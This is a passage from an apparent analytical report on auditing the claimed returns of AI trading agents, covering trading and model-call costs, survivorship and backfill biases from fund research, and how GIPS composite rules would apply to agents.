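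These estimates are rough because each run had two assets and only twelve decisions, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. With ten assets, agreement in volatile markets rose to 0.85. Rankings by total return also changed less than rankings by Sharpe ratio (0.70 against 0.21 in volatile markets), since a delayed fill can greatly change the volatility of twelve returns with little effect on the final balance. The result is most relevant to short contests with few assets and closely matched scores.

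### Market impact and capacity

A common approximation of market impact is the square-root formula:

Impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Here Q is the size of the order, V is the asset's average daily volume, σ is its daily volatility and Y is a constant, usually near 1, that analysts estimate from real orders. Wang's backtest sets Y to 1. At that value, an order for 0.01% of daily volume in a share with 2% daily volatility costs 2 basis points and an order for 1% costs 20, so an order 100 times larger costs ten times as much per dollar.

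The formula also gives a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can manage before impact cancels out the profit. Suppose an agent splits its account equally between ten stocks, each with 2% volatility and $50 million of daily trading. It earns 20 basis points on each round trip (a purchase and the later sale) after commission and spread but before impact.

| Account | Order size | Impact, both sides | Profit per round trip |
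|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 1.8 basis points | 18.2 basis points |
| $556,000 | $55,600 | 13.3 basis points | 6.7 basis points |
| $1.25 million | $125,000 | 20 basis points | 0 |

Profit in dollars peaks at an account size of about $556,000, four ninths of the size at which it disappears. A return earned on $10,000 is weak evidence of what the same agent would earn on $1 million. Xue reran the simple policies with $30 million instead of $100,000. No order came near the volume limit with $100,000, but with $30 million the limit cut between 33% and 95% of fills. The ranking of the policies barely changed.

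### Financing and other fees

An agent with $10,000 that holds a $30,000 position in perpetual futures pays $9 a day if the funding rate is 0.01% every eight hours and it is on the paying side. Over a year, that is about 33% of its capital. At the same rate, an agent that holds positions for two hours would pay only a quarter of a basis point of the position's value each time. Short sellers of shares pay a lending fee and owe the lender any dividends, and investors who borrow to buy shares pay interest. Idle cash usually earns interest, so a backtest that credits none understates the agent's return.

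Fees on blockchain exchanges can be much higher than those on stock exchanges. Barton and colleagues report that each swap in the DX Terminal Pro contest cost 2.3%. Buying and selling a token at an unchanged price therefore lost about 4.5% of the money spent, and the token's price had to rise 4.8% for the agent to break even. The agents traded about $20 million in 21 days, so the swap fees came to roughly $460,000.

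Management fees are deducted after these costs. If an account gains 15% after trading costs and the manager takes 2% of assets plus 20% of the remaining profit, the customer keeps 10.4%. A flat subscription takes a larger share of a small account. At $20 a month, it costs 2.4% a year on $10,000 and 0.24% on $100,000.

### How turnover multiplies costs

Turnover is the value of everything an agent buys and sells in a year divided by the average value of its account.

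Annual trading cost ≈ turnover × cost per side

An agent that invests its whole account every morning and sells everything in the evening trades twice its account value a day, or 504 times its value over 252 trading days. If each purchase or sale costs 5 basis points, the daily round trip costs 10, which adds up to about 25 percentage points a year before compounding. Nguyen and Pham give a range of 25 to 50 points for round trips of 10 to 20 basis points. With compounding, a daily loss of 10 basis points multiplies the final balance by 0.777, so an agent that earned 30% before costs would finish the year with a gain of about 1%.

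Some publishers count both purchases and sales in turnover, and others count only one side. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) reports one-way turnover for readability but calculates costs from two-way volume. Multiplying a one-way figure by a cost per side gives half the true cost.

Dividing the gross return by two-way turnover gives the break-even cost, the cost per side at which the profit disappears. Zhang recommends reporting it with every result so that readers can compare it with their own trading costs. The same division works for a margin over a benchmark. The best JPMorgan agent beat the 60/40 portfolio by 0.7 points a year. At 5 basis points per side, that margin would disappear if the agent's extra trading each year came to 14 times its portfolio's value.

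*CosmosAlpha* (2026), which uses language models to search for stock-picking signals, backtested its strategies on large Chinese companies from 2021 to 2025 at several trading-cost levels. The best strategy earned 4.01% a year when each purchase or sale cost 10 basis points and lost 0.53% a year at 20. It would therefore have broken even at about 19 basis points, and the difference between the two returns implies that it traded roughly 45 times its account value a year.

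Weak signals that change quickly may have a break-even cost lower than anyone's actual trading costs. Wang had a GPT model score the tone of news headlines, and the scores slightly predicted the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day, so a cost of 2.7 basis points per side was enough to erase the gap in returns between the best- and worst-ranked groups, and Wang assumes a cost of at least 5 in the backtest.

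### Model calls, data and supervision

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. The cost of one call is:

Input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The auditor needs both input and output token counts, because providers usually charge more for output. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of options trading, eight models used between 90 and 128 million tokens each, but the ratio of input to output ranged from about 2:1 to 78:1. Two models with similar totals can therefore have very different bills.

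In June 2026, the DX Research Group replayed 416 decisions from its fleet with several models. The whole set cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5, or about 2 cents and 49 cents per decision. The group scored each model by how far its decisions fell short of the best achievable result. All three models compared scored between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points, a difference far too small to tell them apart, at least on replays from seven days of trading.

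DX Terminal Pro's agents made a decision about every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At that rate the more expensive model would cost $141 a day, or 1.4% of a $10,000 account. The table applies the June costs to agents that trade all year round, as crypto agents can.

| One decision every | Cheaper model, per year | Account at which that is 1% | Dearer model, per year | Account at which that is 1% |
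|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | $2,085 | $208,000 | $51,450 | $5.1 million |
| Hour | $174 | $17,400 | $4,290 | $429,000 |
| Day | $7 | $720 | $179 | $17,900 |

Prices change often, so an auditor should redo this table with the token counts and price list from the period of the claim. Computing costs also interact with capacity. The hypothetical strategy above makes the most money with an account of about $556,000. At that size, running the more expensive model every five minutes would cost 9% of the account a year, so no account size would suit both the strategy and the model.

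A system with several agents needs more model calls per decision. Nguyen and Pham estimate $0.50 to $2.00 per daily decision for a seven-agent system. Over 252 trading days, that is $126 to $504, or 1.3% to 5% of a $10,000 account.

More computing does not reliably lead to better trades. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three families of models rank 100 US shares on each of 241 days in 2024. They bought the top ten, sold the bottom ten short and charged 10 basis points on every purchase and sale. Raising the models' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the next gave no reliable improvement in any of nine tests, though the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small gain. In a repeat of the test using news with company names removed, extra reasoning lowered the DeepSeek model's return by 9 basis points a day.

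For a small account, supervision can cost more than the model. An owner who spends ten minutes each trading day approving orders works 42 hours a year. At $50 an hour, that is $2,100, or 21% of a $10,000 account. Owners may not want to price their time this way, but a comparison of an agent with an index fund should at least include the hours. Data subscriptions are also fixed costs, which an operator with many accounts can divide among its customers.

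### When costs change the conclusion

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which language models act as the analysts, traders and risk managers of a trading firm. On five stocks over one year, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. Xu and colleagues warn that the published results are not enough to reconstruct the ratio or account for every cost, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

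In other studies, the leading agent kept its lead after trading costs. *EvolveTrade* (2026) led its rival agents in the same three of six test periods with and without a charge of 10 basis points on traded value. *AEL* (2026), an agent that adjusts its strategy by reviewing its past results, lost about 0.8 of its Sharpe ratio when costs rose from zero to 20 basis points but stayed in first place. Both studies applied costs to trades the agents had already chosen.

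The DX fleet's paper-trading engine left out more. Besides charging no funding, it filled every order at the current market price with no slippage, and it liquidated leveraged positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. Its fee also changed twice, from 4.5 basis points per side to 14.5 and then to 5.5. An agent that traded mostly in the expensive weeks would look worse than an identical one that traded in the cheap weeks. The remedy is to restate every result at one common fee:

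Restated profit = profit before fees − value traded × common fee

Barton and colleagues use a fee of 5.5 basis points, which increases the fleet's loss from $148,000 before fees to $217,000. The difference implies about $125 million of trading, so each basis point of slippage that the engine left out would have added roughly $12,500 to the loss.

### Fixed trades or a full rerun

Applying a fee to a fixed list of past trades does not account for the cash the fee would have taken from later trades. *AlphaOpsBench* compared this method with rerunning the same strategies with fees included. With $1,000 of capital, the two methods agreed almost exactly. With $20 of capital and a 1% fee, one strategy lost $0.20 on the fixed list and $8.99 in the rerun. A fixed list can therefore greatly understate the effect of costs on a small or fully invested account. It can also overstate the effect. Another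 strategy lost less in the rerun because fees had used up cash it would have put into losing trades.

Xu and colleagues recommend doing both calculations, starting with the fixed list. On a fixed list, extra fees can only lower the final balance, but they can raise the Sharpe ratio. Suppose an agent earns 5% in one month and 1% in the next, and pays fees of two percentage points in the first. Its average return falls from 3% to 2%, but its volatility halves from 2.8% to 1.4%, so its Sharpe ratio (ignoring the risk-free rate) rises from 1.06 to 1.41. Reports of a net Sharpe ratio should therefore always include the net return.

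A fee changes the account balance, which is part of each prompt, so testing a language-model agent at a different cost level requires calling the model again. The auditor needs several reruns at each level to separate the effect of the fee from the randomness of the model's answers.

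## Accounting for the agents and periods left out

An accurate net return can still mislead if it covers only the agents and months that someone chose to publish. Suppose an operator starts twelve agents and shuts down the nine worst. The records of the remaining three may balance and include every cost, but a customer who had picked one of the twelve at random would probably have done worse than all three.

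Mutual funds and hedge funds have the same problem, and finance researchers have measured it for more than thirty years. Fund companies close losing funds, add old results to a new fund's record, test funds in private, or never report results. Each practice distorts the averages differently and needs its own correction.

### A thousand agents with no skill

Suppose 1,000 agents trade for a year without any skill. Their returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20%. At the end of the year the operator closes every agent that returned less than −10%. Two formulas give the result:

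Share that survives = 1 − Φ(c ÷ σ)

Survivors' average return = σ × φ(c ÷ σ) ÷ (1 − Φ(c ÷ σ))

Here c is the cutoff (−10%), σ is the standard deviation (20%), Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, and φ is the height of its curve at that value. About 691 of the 1,000 agents remain, and their average return is 20% × 0.352 ÷ 0.691, or 10.2%. The 309 closed agents averaged −22.8%, so the average for all 1,000 is zero.

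The survivors also look more reliable than they are. About 72% of them made money, compared with half of the original group, and the standard deviation of their returns was 13.9% instead of 20%. An investor who invests in them at the start of the second year should still expect a return of zero. If the operator applies the same cutoff again, about 478 agents remain, with an average recorded gain of 10% in each of the two years.

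### Survivorship bias in mutual funds

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from measuring only the funds that still exist. *Dead-and-Buried Funds Would Alter 'Averages' -- If Included* (Damato, 1997) reports that the data firm Lipper originally put the average 1986 return of 568 diversified US stock funds at 13.39%. Ten years later, Lipper's figure for 1986 was 14.65%, because it now averaged only the 434 funds still in business. The two figures imply that the other 134 funds had earned an average of about 9.3%.

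The Princeton economist Burton Malkiel measured survivorship bias using Lipper's fund data. From 1982 to 1991, funds that lasted the whole period gained an average of 17.09% a year, while all the funds that existed in each year gained an average of 15.69%. The S&P 500 gained 17.52% a year, so counting only the survivors made funds appear to almost match the index, when the average fund trailed it by nearly two percentage points.

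Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, started with the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and followed each one forward. When one fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received. They estimated survivorship bias at 90.6 basis points a year.

The size of survivorship bias depends on how long a period the researcher studies. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. Those 725 funds had trailed the survivors by about four percentage points a year.

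| Length of sample | Survivorship bias, points a year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.66 |
| 20 years | 0.94 |
| 34 years | 1.06 |

Carhart and colleagues attribute the increase to how companies decide which funds to close. If a company looks at the last three years of returns, a fund's 1990 return counts in its decisions in 1990, 1991 and 1992. A surviving fund's 1990 return has therefore been through three decisions, but its return in the final year of the sample has been through only one. Longer samples contain a larger share of returns that have been through all three.

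Some periods show little or no survivorship bias. Damato reported that John Bogle, chairman of the index-fund company Vanguard, estimated it at 0.3 percentage points a year for the decade to 1997, while Morningstar's preliminary data for the same decade showed none. Bogle expected more bias in periods with a long market fall, when companies close more funds. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, from the fund company Dimensional, gives a newer estimate for US stock funds from 1991 to 2020. The median alpha (the return left after subtracting what a fund's market exposures earned) was −0.84% a year among survivors and −1.44% among all funds, a bias of 0.60 percentage points.

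### How closures distort evidence of skill

Closures can also make past success seem to predict future success. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) showed that this can happen when funds differ in volatility. Suppose half of the 1,000 agents have a standard deviation of 10% and the other half 40%, still with no skill. The operator closes any agent that loses more than 10% in either of two years. The less volatile survivors average 2.9% in each year and the more volatile ones 25.8%. Most of the first year's leaders will be volatile agents, which will tend to lead again in the second year.

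Carhart and colleagues found the opposite distortion in real mutual fund data, where leaving out the closed funds weakened the evidence that good performance continues. When companies judge funds on several years of results, a fund that loses twice is the most likely to close, while one that loses and then wins stays open. The surviving sample then contains too many funds whose luck reversed. So to assess whether an agent's success is likely to last, an auditor needs to know the operator's rule for closing agents.

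A database can also list every dead fund and still lack their returns. The Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) called its mutual fund database free of survivorship bias. Elton, Gruber and Blake (2001), in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database*, compared it with their own list from 1976. CRSP had no monthly returns for 51 of the small funds, and 50 of those had merged or closed.

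They estimated the effect by weighting the alphas of surviving and vanished funds, which were −0.13% and −2.88% a year in their earlier data, by the number of each in the sample. Of the 281 funds with complete monthly returns, 66 had vanished, which gives an average alpha of −0.77%. Of all 342 funds, 125 had vanished, which gives −1.13%. Leaving out the funds with incomplete returns therefore raised the average by 36 basis points, about 40% of the original survivorship bias.

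### Backfill

Hedge funds do not have to publish their returns, but many report to commercial databases to attract investors. A manager can trade for two years, join a database after a good run and have the earlier returns added to the record. Managers with poor early results tend not to join. The resulting error is backfill bias, and its size follows from two quantities:

Backfill bias = (return before listing − return after listing) × share of the record from before listing

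Malkiel and Saha found, in data for 1995 to 2003, that returns from before listing were 7.3 percentage points a year higher than returns from after it. If 40% of a database's returns come from before listing, a gap of that size inflates the average by 2.9 points.

Fung and Hsieh (2000), in *Performance Characteristics of Hedge Funds and Commodity Funds*, deleted each fund's first 12 months and estimated the backfill bias at 1.4 percentage points a year. Many later researchers also cut the first 12 or 24 months. Jorion and Schwarz (2019), in *The Fix Is In*, found that this leaves most of the backfilled returns in the data. In their 2017 draft, the median fund had 16 months of backfilled returns, but a tenth of funds had more than six years. Cutting 24 months from every fund reduced the backfilled share of all returns only from about 40% to 30%.

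Jorion and Schwarz recommend deleting everything before the date on which the fund joined the database. For TASS, one of the largest databases, the choice of correction changes the average return considerably:

| Correction | Average return, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 10.16% |
| First 12 months removed | 9.11% |
| First 24 months removed | 8.82% |
| First 36 months removed | 8.76% |
| Returns before the listing date removed, using TASS's own dates | 7.03% |
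| The same, with missing dates reconstructed | 5.66% |

The last two rows differ because TASS stopped recording listing dates after March 2011. Standard software treats a fund with a blank date as having no backfilled returns. Jorion and Schwarz rebuilt the missing dates from monthly copies of the database.

Backfill also keeps changing the data for past years. In a 2006 copy of the TASS hedge fund database, 6% of the returns for 2005 came from before the funds were listed. In a copy from a decade later, the figure was 41%, because funds that joined in the meantime had added their 2005 results. Correcting for backfill removed an apparent advantage of small and young funds over large and old ones, but good quarters still tended to follow good quarters, so some of the persistence in hedge fund returns may be genuine.

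### Incubation

Incubation means starting several funds in private, opening the best one to the public and closing the rest. The published fund's record can be accurate and still overstate its skill. If a company starts five funds with no skill and a standard deviation of 20% in annual returns, the best of the five gains 23% on average in its first year.

Evans (2010), whose results Jorion and Schwarz summarise, found that companies had incubated 23% of US stock funds. Before opening to the public, these funds beat funds without an incubation period by 9.8 percentage points a year, or by 1.4 to 3.5 points after adjusting for risk. Evans proposes deleting all returns from before a fund received its public ticker symbol.

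A related practice is to attach a private partnership's record to a new mutual fund. By 1997 regulators were allowing this for some funds, and Damato reported that the president of Lipper considered it a much bigger issue than survivorship.

### Voluntary reporting

The corrections above work only for funds that reported at some point. *Out of the Dark* (Aiken, Clifford and Ellis, 2013) used the filings of funds of hedge funds, which invest in many hedge funds at once, to get returns for hedge funds that had never joined a commercial database. Some funds of hedge funds must file their holdings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the 2009 draft used filings from 117 of them, according to CXO Advisory's *Is Voluntarily Reported Performance Data Misleading?*. From 2000 to 2008, funds that reported to databases did significantly better than funds that never did.

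This result was not obvious in advance, because a manager who already has enough clients has no reason to advertise, so the missing funds might have been the best ones. *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings* (Agarwal, Fos and Jiang, 2013) matched the quarterly shareholdings that large US managers must disclose to five databases. Managers began reporting after unusually good returns that did not last, and returns worsened after they stopped reporting. Jorion and Schwarz put the fall in returns around the listing date at about 7.2 points a year.

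Database companies cannot easily correct for losses that occur after a manager stops reporting, because a manager who plans to close a fund has no incentive to submit returns for its last months.

Getmansky, Lee and Lo (2015), in *Hedge Funds*, corrected hedge fund returns for survivorship and backfill bias. LeCompte, in *Recent Hedge Fund Performance and Research*, reports that this lowered the annual return for 1996 to 2014 from 12.6% to 6.3%. Over those 19 years, $10,000 would have grown to about $95,000 at the uncorrected rate and $32,000 at the corrected one.

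### Revised and smoothed returns

Managers can also change returns they have already reported. Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2011) compared successive copies of hedge fund databases from 2007 to 2011 and found changes to older performance records. The latest copy alone would not have shown these changes. Saving a dated copy of each record when it first appears makes later changes detectable.

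Smoothing spreads a gain or loss over several periods. It can be deliberate, or it can come from valuing rarely traded assets at old prices. Suppose a fund's true monthly returns average 1%, with volatility of 4%, and each reported return is the average of that month's true return and the previous month's. The average reported return is still 1%, but volatility falls to 2.8%. The monthly Sharpe ratio, ignoring the risk-free rate, rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

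An auditor can test for smoothing by checking whether each month's return is correlated with the previous month's. In this example the correlation is 0.5, although the true returns are unrelated. An agent that holds thinly traded tokens could produce the same correlation without anyone intending it.

### The same practices among AI agents

Researchers have documented some of these practices among AI agents. Others are inferences from the fund research and from how easily an operator can start, stop or restart a program.

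| Practice among funds | Possible equivalent among agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closing losing funds | Retiring a model or deleting a losing agent | Inference |
| Merging or renaming funds | Relaunching an agent under a new name | A documented name change |
| Adding old returns | Resetting an account and counting from the new start | Inference |
| Incubation | Running private tests and publishing the best | Documented in one research system |
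| Voluntary reporting | Posting a screenshot of one winner | Inference |
| Changing what a database includes | Changing a contest's rules between seasons | Inference for contests; one fleet's fee changes are documented |
| Revising past returns | Editing a dashboard | Inference |

The project ai16z, whose treasury and token holders appear in Yu and colleagues' study of crypto agents, changed its name to ElizaOS in January 2025 to avoid confusion with the venture firm a16z. A search under one name can miss results published under the other, even if nobody has hidden anything. Elton and colleagues found the reverse error in CRSP, which recorded one fund as liquidated when it had only changed its name.

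FinMem is a trading system that gives a language model several layers of memory. Xu and colleagues report that its developers chose its risk setting by comparing returns during the test period. The published score therefore comes from the best-performing setting, much like an incubated fund's record, although the developers disclosed the choice in their paper. They also ran five repeated trials, but these measure how much results vary between runs of the chosen setting and do not correct for the selection.

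Results also depend on the test period. Nguyen and Pham cite a re-evaluation in which FinMem's 23.26% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22.04% loss. The re-evaluation changed the dates slightly and added trading costs, so the dates explain only part of the reversal. Other studies also used short tests, which leave room to choose the dates. Of the ten studies in Xu and colleagues' review that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

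Resetting an account can hide a loss in the same way. Suppose a paper-trading agent loses 40%, its owner resets the balance to $10,000, and it then gains 30%. The dashboard shows +30%, but the time-weighted return over both periods is 0.6 × 1.3 − 1, or −22%. The record should show the reset as a deposit of simulated money.

A change of rules makes an all-time ranking hard to interpret. If a contest lowers its leverage limit after the first season, agents from the two seasons had different opportunities to gain and lose. Models retired after the first season may also drop out of the ranking. The auditor should keep each season separate and include every entrant. Conditions can also change within a single record, as in the DX Research Group's paper-trading fleet, where the fee changed twice.

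### Why fund figures cannot be carried over

Subtracting Elton and colleagues' mutual fund estimate of 0.9 points a year from an agent's return is not a reliable correction. Xu and colleagues warn that the sizes found for mutual funds do not transfer directly. Nguyen and Pham mention the estimate when they discuss the stocks on which researchers test agents, but add that the effect is larger for individual stocks. Choosing only stocks that still exist is also a separate error in a backtest from leaving out agents.

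The formulas for the thousand agents show why. Carhart and colleagues ran a simulation that matched the rate at which US mutual funds disappear, assuming that their returns had a standard deviation of 5%. In the version where companies look only at the latest year, the formulas give the same answer as the simulation. The other rows use invented agents with no skill:

| Group | Standard deviation | Closed below | Share closed each year | Bias in survivors' average |
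|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mutual funds | 5% | −9.06% | 3.5% | 0.4 points |
| Calm agents | 10% | −10% | 15.9% | 2.9 points |
| Agents in the main example | 20% | −10% | 30.9% | 10.2 points |
| Volatile agents | 40% | −10% | 40.1% | 25.8 points |

With nearly the same cutoff, the bias ranges from under half a point to almost 26 points. Agents that trade crypto with leverage can be far more volatile than a diversified stock fund. They are also easier to close, because an agent's owner can just stop the program, while a mutual fund company needs its shareholders' approval to merge or liquidate a fund.

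Subtracting the average survivorship bias from a particular agent's return, even when that average is correct, makes sense only if every agent has the same expected return. If some agents have skill, they are more likely to survive, and part of the gap between survivors and the rest reflects that skill. An auditor therefore needs the records of the closed agents and cannot substitute a standard percentage deduction.

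### Building the list from launch records

The method Elton and colleagues used for funds also works for agents. The auditor lists every agent that started between two dates, without looking at returns, then follows each one to the present or to its end. For a firm's own agents, sources for this list include account openings, software logs and the model provider's bills. An unpublished run still costs money, so a month of heavy charges with no published results needs an explanation. For a contest, the source is the list of entrants on the first day.

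Public sources can help account for crypto agents, but no single source is complete. Yu and colleagues started from roughly 1,900 traded projects and 182 venture-funded companies, and only 52 appeared in both lists. Neither list would include an agent with no traded token and no outside investors. Of the ten projects the team examined closely, four ran in customers' own wallets, so outsiders had no common treasury to inspect.

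Identification numbers can reveal gaps in a record. Jorion and Schwarz used them to estimate when funds joined a database that gave no listing dates. The database company numbers funds roughly in order of arrival, so funds with neighbouring numbers probably joined at about the same time, and all of them must have been operating by then. For five consecutive funds, the method gave an estimate of December 2008, and the actual date was the end of November. The same idea should work for a platform that numbers its agents. If an operator publishes agents 3, 8 and 11, the auditor should ask what happened to the others.

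Each agent on the list needs a start date, an end date, a reason for ending and a final account value. If the operator moves the money to a replacement agent, the evaluator should keep tracking it there, as Elton and colleagues did with merged funds. Returns from before the operator publicly announced the agent belong in a separate column, since the operator could have backfilled them. Human managers who follow the GIPS standards handle part of this problem by combining similar accounts into composites.

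Some results will still be missing, and the auditor can work out how much they matter:

Break-even return of the missing agents = −(published agents × their average return) ÷ missing agents

Suppose 40 agents entered a contest and the organiser published 25 results, with an average gain of 6%. If the missing 15 lost an average of 10%, the average for all 40 would be zero. If they did as badly as the closed agents in the main example, the average for all 40 would be a loss of 4.8%.

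Even with a complete list of agents, the order of averaging matters. In the main example, suppose the 691 survivors trade for a second year and average zero that year. Averaging all active agents within each year gives the correct answer, zero in both years. Averaging each agent's yearly returns first, and then averaging across agents, gives −3.5%. The closed agents' records end after a bad year, so their bad luck counts in full, while the survivors' good first year is averaged with an ordinary second one.

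Sometimes there is no list of every agent launched. Fung and Hsieh faced a similar problem with hedge funds and proposed measuring their performance through the funds that invest in them, because those investors' returns include losses on hedge funds that later closed. The nearest equivalent for agents is the combined profit or loss of everyone who used a platform. One such total is the DX fleet's loss of $217,000, calculated with a common fee, although most of the money was simulated.

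## What GIPS and advertising law require of human managers

Investment firms can also gain by showing only their best accounts, and the industry has long had rules against it. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are voluntary rules for calculating and presenting returns. CFA Institute, a non-profit association of investment professionals, administers the standards, which first appeared in 1999. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also has binding rules on advertising by investment advisers.

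### Who can claim compliance

The current rules are in CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019) and took effect in January 2020. To claim compliance, a business must be an investment firm, or a subsidiary or division that presents itself to the public as a distinct business. It must apply the rules to everything it manages, so it cannot claim compliance for its best fund alone. It also cannot say that it complies "except for" one rule. It must have complied for at least five years, or for its whole history if it is younger than that.

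Firms that claim GIPS compliance must notify CFA Institute by 30 June each year. A firm that misses the date cannot claim compliance until it files, according to *Annual GIPS Compliance Notification Deadline is June 30, 2026*, a reminder from the compliance consultancy ACA Group.

More than 1,600 organisations, including the 25 largest asset managers, claim compliance with GIPS, according to *Global Investment Performance Standards* (Shashoua, 2026). Managers of alternative investments, such as private equity, are much less interested because their investors seldom insist on it. In a 2024 survey of asset owners such as pension funds, 68% required or asked about compliance for liquid assets and 8% for illiquid ones, according to ACA Group's *Key Updates from the 2025 GIPS Standards Conference*.

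CFA Institute has added little to the 2020 rules that is relevant to agents. Guidance for outsourced chief investment officers, who advise an institution on its strategy and also manage its money, took effect on 31 December 2025 (CFA Institute, 2026). A guide to explaining where a return came from followed in autumn 2026, but it is not part of the standards. CFA Institute's *Work in Process* lists a further exposure draft, open for comment until 15 December 2026. *GIPS Standards & Regulatory Update* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the drafts in preparation in March included a handbook for verifiers and guidance on trade errors. The trade-error guidance could matter for agents, since a program that misreads its own holdings can place mistaken orders all day.

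### Composites

The main GIPS safeguard against a firm reporting only its best account is the composite, which combines all accounts managed under one strategy into one record. Every fee-paying, discretionary account (one where the firm is free to carry out its strategy) must belong to at least one composite. The firm weights each account's return by the money in it.

Suppose an operator runs the same agent in three customer accounts, and the second customer leaves after the first quarter:

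| Account | Start | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | +6% | +5% |
| B | $30,000 | −10% | Closed |
| C | $20,000 | +2% | −1% |

In the first quarter, the accounts together gained $400 on $100,000, or 0.4%. In the second, A and C gained $2,446 on $73,400, or 3.3%. The composite's return for the half-year is therefore 3.7%. The operator could raise this to 8.4% by deleting B from the history, or advertise 11.3% by showing only A. GIPS prohibits both, because closed accounts must stay in the composite's past results.

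Other rules prevent less obvious forms of the same manipulation. A firm cannot redefine a composite retroactively. It can move an account to another composite if the client asks for a different mandate and the firm documents the request, or if the firm redefines the composite, but not because of a tactical change. The account's earlier results stay in the original composite. If every account leaves a composite, its record ends, and if the composite later restarts, the firm cannot link the new record to the old one.

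A firm may exclude accounts too small for the strategy, but it must disclose the minimum size and cannot change it retroactively. Shashoua cites an ACA Group finding that 60% of firms with over $10 billion use such minimums. For agents sold to the public, a $5,000 minimum might exclude most customers.

Composites can also miss losses in short-lived accounts, which matters more for agents than for pension accounts. A composite includes an account only for complete measurement periods, and a firm can choose a period as long as a month. If an agent's account opens on 1 March, loses 60% and closes on 12 March, a monthly composite never includes the loss. An auditor of leveraged agents should ask for daily composites or keep each closed account in the record through its final balance.

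Incubation is another gap. Composites must include fee-paying accounts but can leave out others, so an operator never has to report private tests with its own money. A strategy is harder to hide once a firm has offered it. The firm must keep a closed composite on its list for at least five years, and a prospective client can get the report on any listed composite, but only by asking for it.

### What a report must contain

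A GIPS report starts with at least five years of annual returns, or every year since the composite began if it is newer, and adds a year at a time until it covers at least ten. It also gives the number of accounts, unless there are five or fewer, and a measure of how much their returns varied. For an agent, that measure would show whether a typical customer did as well as the asset-weighted average.

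Firms must include cash when they calculate an account's return. If an agent holds $8,000 of a $10,000 account in cash and earns 10% on the rest, the account's return is 2% plus any interest. If the account borrows, firms must calculate the return on its capital rather than on the leveraged position, and they must disclose material use of leverage.

The benchmark must match the strategy and cannot be a price-only index, which leaves out dividends. An agent that earned 9% appears to beat an index whose price rose 8%, but it trails the index if the index's shares also paid 1.5% in dividends. A firm that finds no suitable benchmark must explain why, and one that changes its benchmark must disclose the date and describe the change.

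GIPS defines "gross" more strictly than many publishers of backtests do. Gross-of-fees returns subtract trading costs, and net-of-fees returns also subtract the management fee. Neither necessarily subtracts the cost of model calls. If customers pay that cost separately and it is material, the firm must disclose it, much as it would a charge for research.

A composite must contain only actual assets, so it cannot include simulated results. A firm also cannot join a backtest to a live record. An agent with ten years of backtests and four months of live trading therefore has a four-month record, which is too short to annualize. The firm can show the backtest beside that record if it labels the backtest as supplemental information.

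Under GIPS, a firm that finds a material error in a report must correct it, disclose the change for at least a year, and send the new version to its verifier and to current clients who received the old one. It must also make every reasonable effort to reach current prospective clients who received the old version, but need not send the correction to former clients. Outside GIPS, firms have little or no regulatory guidance on errors in marketing materials, according to CFA Institute's *How Do Firms Treat Errors in Investment Performance?* (2023).

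### What verification tests

A firm may hire an independent verifier, and CFA Institute strongly recommends it. The verifier tests whether the firm has suitable policies for maintaining composites and for calculating, presenting and distributing performance, and whether it follows them throughout the business.

Verification gives no assurance that any particular performance report is accurate, and firms have to say so in their reports. A client who wants that assurance for one composite can ask for a performance examination, a separate, optional test of that composite.

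Even a performance examination would not answer most of the questions people have about an agent. A firm could pass even if its returns came from luck, or if fixed rules made trades that its customers credited to a language model. A "GIPS verified" label beside an agent's return would be useful evidence about the firm's bookkeeping but very weak evidence about the agent.

### Applying the rules to an agent

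When a company trades customers' accounts with an agent, the closest equivalent of the GIPS firm is the company itself. The model provider is a supplier, like a vendor of market data. The strategy is the mandate the company offers, such as "large US shares without leverage", and each customer's money is an account. The harder cases come when something changes:

| Change | Treatment under the closest GIPS rule |
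|---|---|
| The operator installs a new model but keeps the mandate | The record continues, and the operator discloses the date and both versions as a significant event |
| The operator rewrites the prompt but keeps the mandate | The record continues, with the same disclosure if the change is significant |
| The operator changes the mandate from shares to leveraged crypto | The new strategy gets a new composite, and the old results stay in the old one |
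| A customer chooses a riskier setting | The account moves to the composite for that setting and leaves its past results behind |
| A customer insists on approving every order | The account stays out of all composites, because the operator lacks discretion |
| A customer pauses the agent | The account leaves the composite until the agent resumes |

The first row follows from GIPS, under which a performance record belongs to the firm and reorganising the firm must not alter past results. When a fund manager resigns, the record therefore continues under the replacement. Similarly, an operator that replaces a losing model has little justification for restarting its record, but readers need to know the date of the change.

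Pauses also affect the measurement of risk. In its August newsletter, CFA Institute (2026) confirmed that an account does not affect a composite's volatility while it is excluded from the composite. If customers tend to pause their agents in turbulent weeks, the published volatility will be lower than that of an uninterrupted agent. An agent's report should therefore say how many accounts were paused and when.

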